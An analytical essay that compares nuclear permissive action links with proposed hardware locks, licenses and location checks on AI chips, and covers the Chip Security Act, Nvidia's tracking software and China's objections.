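Eleven days after the Times story, Tim Dierks suggested on a cryptography mailing list that someone develop an open-source PAL. Any country could then study the design and build the lock itself. Dierks thought some nuclear states would benefit from the education, and pointed out that even if the United States shared its technology, "the recipient may not really trust the source".

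Bellovin (2007), in *Open-source PAL*, replied that the project would probably not be fruitful. He thought it was easy to design a circuit that kept a bomb from arming, but "the hard part is doing so with high assurance against attacks". Such assurance depends on the design of the particular weapon. The Times had similarly reported that the delicate details concerned how to bury the link deep inside a weapon so that terrorists could not disable it.

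His objection is convincing if the goal is a finished PAL that any country could install. Engineers could not learn from a published circuit how a thief could bypass it in their own warhead, and they could not ask the public for help without publishing the warhead's design too. A country would also need to verify that its factory had built the published circuit and nothing else.

The proposal is more promising for the parts of a lock that do not depend on the warhead. Specialists could publish and criticize methods for checking a code, limiting wrong tries and changing codes without revealing them to the custodian. By Bellovin's standard, the vital secret should not be inside the lock, so publishing these parts need not make the lock easier to open. Publishing them would also reduce the recipient's fear of an off switch, because the recipient could build every part itself.

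Someone in the recipient country would still have to test the finished lock by trying to defeat it, as Sandia's black hats did. A country with a small weapons program may have few people who know its warheads well enough to do this and who did not help design the lock. The United States could explain how it organizes such tests without revealing its own weapon designs or asking to see the other country's.

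## What the nuclear record implies for locks on AI chips

A PAL keeps a weapon locked until someone sends the code. Several proposals for AI chips would instead let a chip run only as long as someone keeps approving it. These chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI systems. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia.

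### Licenses, location checks and sealed enclosures

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing. A high-performance chip would work only if it had a license, a digitally signed message from a government or another issuer. If each license covers a limited amount of use, the issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its license.

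They also propose location checks, which could help to enforce American limits on exporting AI chips. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds shows that:

distance from the server ≤ 150 × t kilometers

For example, a chip in Singapore might answer a server there within one or two milliseconds. If someone smuggled it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer in Singapore answer in its place.

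Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese customer who rents one in Malaysia over the internet.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data going in and out. The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details of the work. It could also enforce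 rules, such as by blocking large training jobs that lack a license.

If someone tampered with the enclosure, a sensor would trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys on both chips. The owner could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless it received regular software updates, perhaps every three months.

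Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts the lock inside the AI chip itself. He had earlier helped to propose an off-switch that used the security hardware chips already have. That would be the fastest kind to introduce, but an attacker might defeat it at a single point. The newer design spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block performs some simple but essential task, such as routing data, and works as follows:

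1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the license issuer.
2. The issuer uses a private key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is wired into its circuit, and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its task.

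The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone turns on the chip. Petrie uses this "deadman's switch" because an off signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

### How the proposals invoke nuclear weapons

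Advocates of these mechanisms have mostly compared AI to nuclear weapons because they see both as dangers that rival states have to manage together. Petrie and colleagues write that AI may affect international security as much as nuclear technology has. They open with a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists, who credited Cold War cooperation with helping avert nuclear catastrophe. O'Gara and colleagues argue that states might want to limit military AI as they have limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that chips could help them verify an agreement.

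These comparisons are about arms control, whereas a PAL lets a government control its own weapons and reveals nothing to a rival. RAND did cite PALs directly, but as a model for cooperation with a rival.

An American bill would allow periodic audits of exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, draws a narrower lesson from nuclear inspections, which is that these audits should come at random or with very little notice. Otherwise, a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

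### A comparison part by part

| Part | Nuclear weapons | AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and license | An unlock code opens the weapon until someone relocks it | A license allows a limited amount of use | A license runs out by itself |
| ESD and location check | A sensor detects the conditions of a real delivery | Timed messages limit how far away the chip can be | The sensor needs no outside help, but the location check needs trusted servers |
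| Disablement and key erasure | A vital part becomes unusable | The chip loses its keys, and fuses may destroy it | Without its keys, a chip may still be able to compute unless it also has a lock or fuses |
| Code custody and license issuer | Headquarters of the owning state | A regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states | The issuer may be in a different country from the chip's owner |
| Number of units | Thousands | Millions | One stolen weapon is a catastrophe, but one stolen chip is not |
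| Guards | Soldiers who work for the owning state | Data center staff who work for the chip's owner | If the owner is the adversary, so are the guards |
| Attacker's time | Usually hours or days | Years, if the attacker bought the chips | The seller may have no way to recover the chips |
| Cost of a wrongful lockout | A weapon might fail in a war | Computing stops, possibly in many places at once | Chips run all day, so owners would notice errors constantly |

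Petrie's design meets two of Bellovin's standards for a good lock. A security block holds no secret, only a public key, which can check a license but can't produce one. Petrie also wants engineers to verify from the chip's layout that every path for computing or moving data passes through several blocks.

Expiring licenses also avoid a weakness of nuclear codes, which a headquarters cannot take back once it has sent them. Petrie suggests that chip licenses last for days, which would give the owner time to restore a broken connection to the issuer. But someone who seized a running data center might also be able to use its chips for days.

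A thief who unplugged the chips would lose this advantage, because the chips' allowances would return to zero. But a power failure would have the same effect. If a storm cut both power and internet, the chips would be locked when the power came back, and the owner would need another way to get licenses. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the data by hand.

Thousands of blocks also create the reliability problem that weapon designers had with switches in series. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of getting stuck during the chip's life, and one stuck block makes the chip unusable. With 10,000 blocks, about 1 percent of chips would fail this way. A data center with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 of them. Engineers could design the chip to tolerate a few stuck blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

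### Locks in the owner's own data centers

A company that locked the chips in its own data centers against thieves and disloyal employees would be in much the same position as a government with PALs. It would control the keys, employ the guards and notice a theft quickly. The lock would only have to hold until the police or the company recovered the chips. Even if they never did, the thief would probably have too few chips to train a leading AI model.

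The AI model in a data center is often more valuable to a thief than the chips. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that an employee could copy without touching a chip. A license doesn't protect against this, since the copy would run on any suitable chip, including an unlocked one. FlexHEG would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them.

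Where the company keeps its signing key matters as much as the design of the lock. Interruptions are expensive, so managers would be tempted to automate renewals and put the key on a server in the same building as the chips. An intruder would then have everything needed to run the chips, much as Minuteman crews before 1977 had everything needed to enable their missiles. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

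A lock like this would not restrain the company's own management, for the same reason that a PAL does not restrain a president. But AI companies usually buy their chips from someone else, so a government could require the manufacturer to install a lock and have a regulator issue the licenses. The lock wouldn't need to be perfect, because an American company that tried to break it would also face inspectors, courts and possibly the loss of future chips.

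### Locks on chips sold to a foreign buyer

A foreign buyer can take the chips apart in its own laboratory, with no guards to stop it. If its government supports the effort, the buyer may also have the knowledge, tools and time to defeat a lock. Petrie mainly considers how to defend against a secret project with a billion dollars and no state support. He treats defending against a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious goal, and notes that such a government might have helped design or manufacture them. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against physical attack by states an unsolved research problem.

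Advocates can reply that the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than the chips are worth. An attacker who spends a fixed amount F to find a method, and then v on each of N chips, pays on average:

F/N + v

The fixed cost matters less as the number of chips grows. A billion dollars comes to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but $1,000 per chip for a million. For a large buyer, the lock's value therefore depends mostly on v, the cost of unlocking each additional chip. If the weakness is in software, v may be close to zero.

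Petrie's security blocks are meant to keep v high by forcing the attacker to alter thousands of tiny circuits on every chip. If each alteration succeeded 99.9 percent of the time (an invented rate) and one mistake ruined the chip, an attacker would succeed on 37 percent of chips with 1,000 blocks, but on only about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000. In this respect chips are easier to protect than nuclear weapons, because a thief who gets past a PAL once has a bomb, while an AI developer has to repeat the work on thousands of chips.

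This calculation assumes the attacker must defeat the blocks one at a time, but a stolen signing key or a flaw in the shared design could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in each chip, including some that don't use cryptography. People who know the hardware well would need to attack each design before anyone relied on it, as with Sandia's first coded switch.

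Delaying an unauthorized user is also more useful with chips than with bombs, because chips lose their value faster. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At fourfold a year, a group of chips that could handle the largest run when new would have only a sixteenth of the necessary power two years later. A lock that held for two years would therefore keep the buyer from using those chips to compete at the frontier.

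That argument is convincing if the goal is to preserve a lead, but less so if the goal is to prevent a particular dangerous use. An old chip can do as much computing as when it was new, and better algorithms let it accomplish more. A buyer who unlocked the chips after two years might therefore be able to train a model that had been out of reach when it bought them.

The third reply is that it is hard to hide enough chips to matter. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a leading developer may use more than 100,000 H100s. At up to 700 watts each, they would need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A smuggling ring would have trouble concealing a site like that, and a location check could show investigators where to start looking. But a government may have no reason to hide chips on its own territory. The United States could learn that the chips were in a Chinese data center and still have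 no way to get them back.

These replies make a fairly good case for using locks against smugglers and private companies, who have limited money and have to worry about the police. The case is much weaker for using them against a government willing to break the lock openly. As in Ukraine, delay would then help only if other countries used the time to apply pressure.

### China's questions about the H20

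China objected to the possibility of such controls before Congress had required any. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk that the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits, could be tracked and shut down remotely. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

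The regulator's statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates, cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was already mature. It did not report that anyone had found a hidden switch. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested using Chinese-made chips for sensitive work.

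China may also have had commercial reasons to cast doubt on an American product. But its technical concern was reasonable, for the same reasons that Pakistan was reasonable to fear an off switch in American devices. The American proposals made Nvidia's denial harder to believe, even though they had not become law.

That August, Nvidia rejected the whole idea in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip as a precedent, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor made people distrust it.

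The Clipper Chip comparison applies most strongly to the license issuer. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could authorize every chip that accepted it, and destroying all copies of the key could eventually stop those chips from running. Splitting the key among several parties and keeping backups would reduce these risks but not remove them. Nvidia's criticism of secret backdoors applies less well to licensing, since an issuer could publish the design and tell every buyer about the lock. Even a buyer who accepted the design might refuse to let a foreign government decide when its chips could run.

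The American government has itself treated a supplier's influence as a danger. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models threatened security.

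### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee vote was 42 to 0 (Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*).

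The bill aims mainly to find chips rather than lock them. The June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted them. The March version, which Rehman quotes, counts on-site audits as such a mechanism, so Commerce could satisfy the requirement without changing the chips. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering.

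The bill is more like the rules on custody of nuclear weapons than like a PAL, because the government could learn that a chip was missing but the chip would still work. Under the March version, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any it thought appropriate.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

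By then Nvidia already had a product that did part of the job. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets data center operators monitor their GPUs, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check that chips are where they should be.

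Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports, which reportedly work only with Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. A well-equipped adversary might also be able to fake a chip's location.

In its 2025 post, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional software that the user controls. Under the new requirement, some buyers will have to accept the software to get chips. But Nvidia can still say that it has not built a kill switch, because the software reports on a chip and the announcement describes no way for Nvidia to turn the chip off.

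At least one seller was willing to accept this bargain. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues had predicted this incentive, arguing that reliable checks could let companies keep selling to countries that the United States might otherwise cut off.

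On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but as of early December it had not.

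### Locks that rival states agree on

If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. FlexHEG is meant to provide this proof. PALs offer little guidance because their designers wanted to keep rivals from learning how the locks worked, while a device that enforces an agreement has to be open enough for both sides to trust it.

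Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let every party monitor the factories. They would also separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. These measures address the fear of a hidden off switch, if the factory builds the published design.

Inspectors could check this by taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If a fraction f of a large batch has a secret change, and inspectors examine n chips, the chance that they miss every altered one is:

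(1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 5 percent chance of missing them all. A supplier that wanted to shut down a rival's whole data center would have to alter many more than 1 percent, so even a small sample would probably include an altered chip. Recognizing the change would be harder, because it might involve a few transistors among 80 billion. Inspectors would need excellent equipment and experts from both countries, and the examination would destroy the chips.

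The parties would also have to decide who could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could approve updates together. Suppose two rivals have such an agreement, and their chips stop working unless updated every three months. If both governments must sign each update, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing, though it would normally shut down its own as well. If one signature is enough, either government can exempt its own chips from the rules.

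Requiring both signatures would be especially dangerous in a crisis. A government that expected a war might stop signing if it had a secret reserve of unlocked chips, and its rival might break the agreement early to avoid being caught unprepared. Petrie and colleagues discuss rules that would permanently allow certain kinds of work. Such rules would limit the damage by letting hospitals and banks keep running if the two governments stopped cooperating, while large training runs would still need approval.

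Even a perfect enclosure would control only the chips inside it. Both countries already have large numbers of ordinary chips, and a state with its own factories could secretly make more, just as a nuclear state could build a weapon without a PAL. The parties would therefore have to count existing chips and watch new production. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply chain. This concentration makes production easier to monitor but also gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry before it agrees to any locks.
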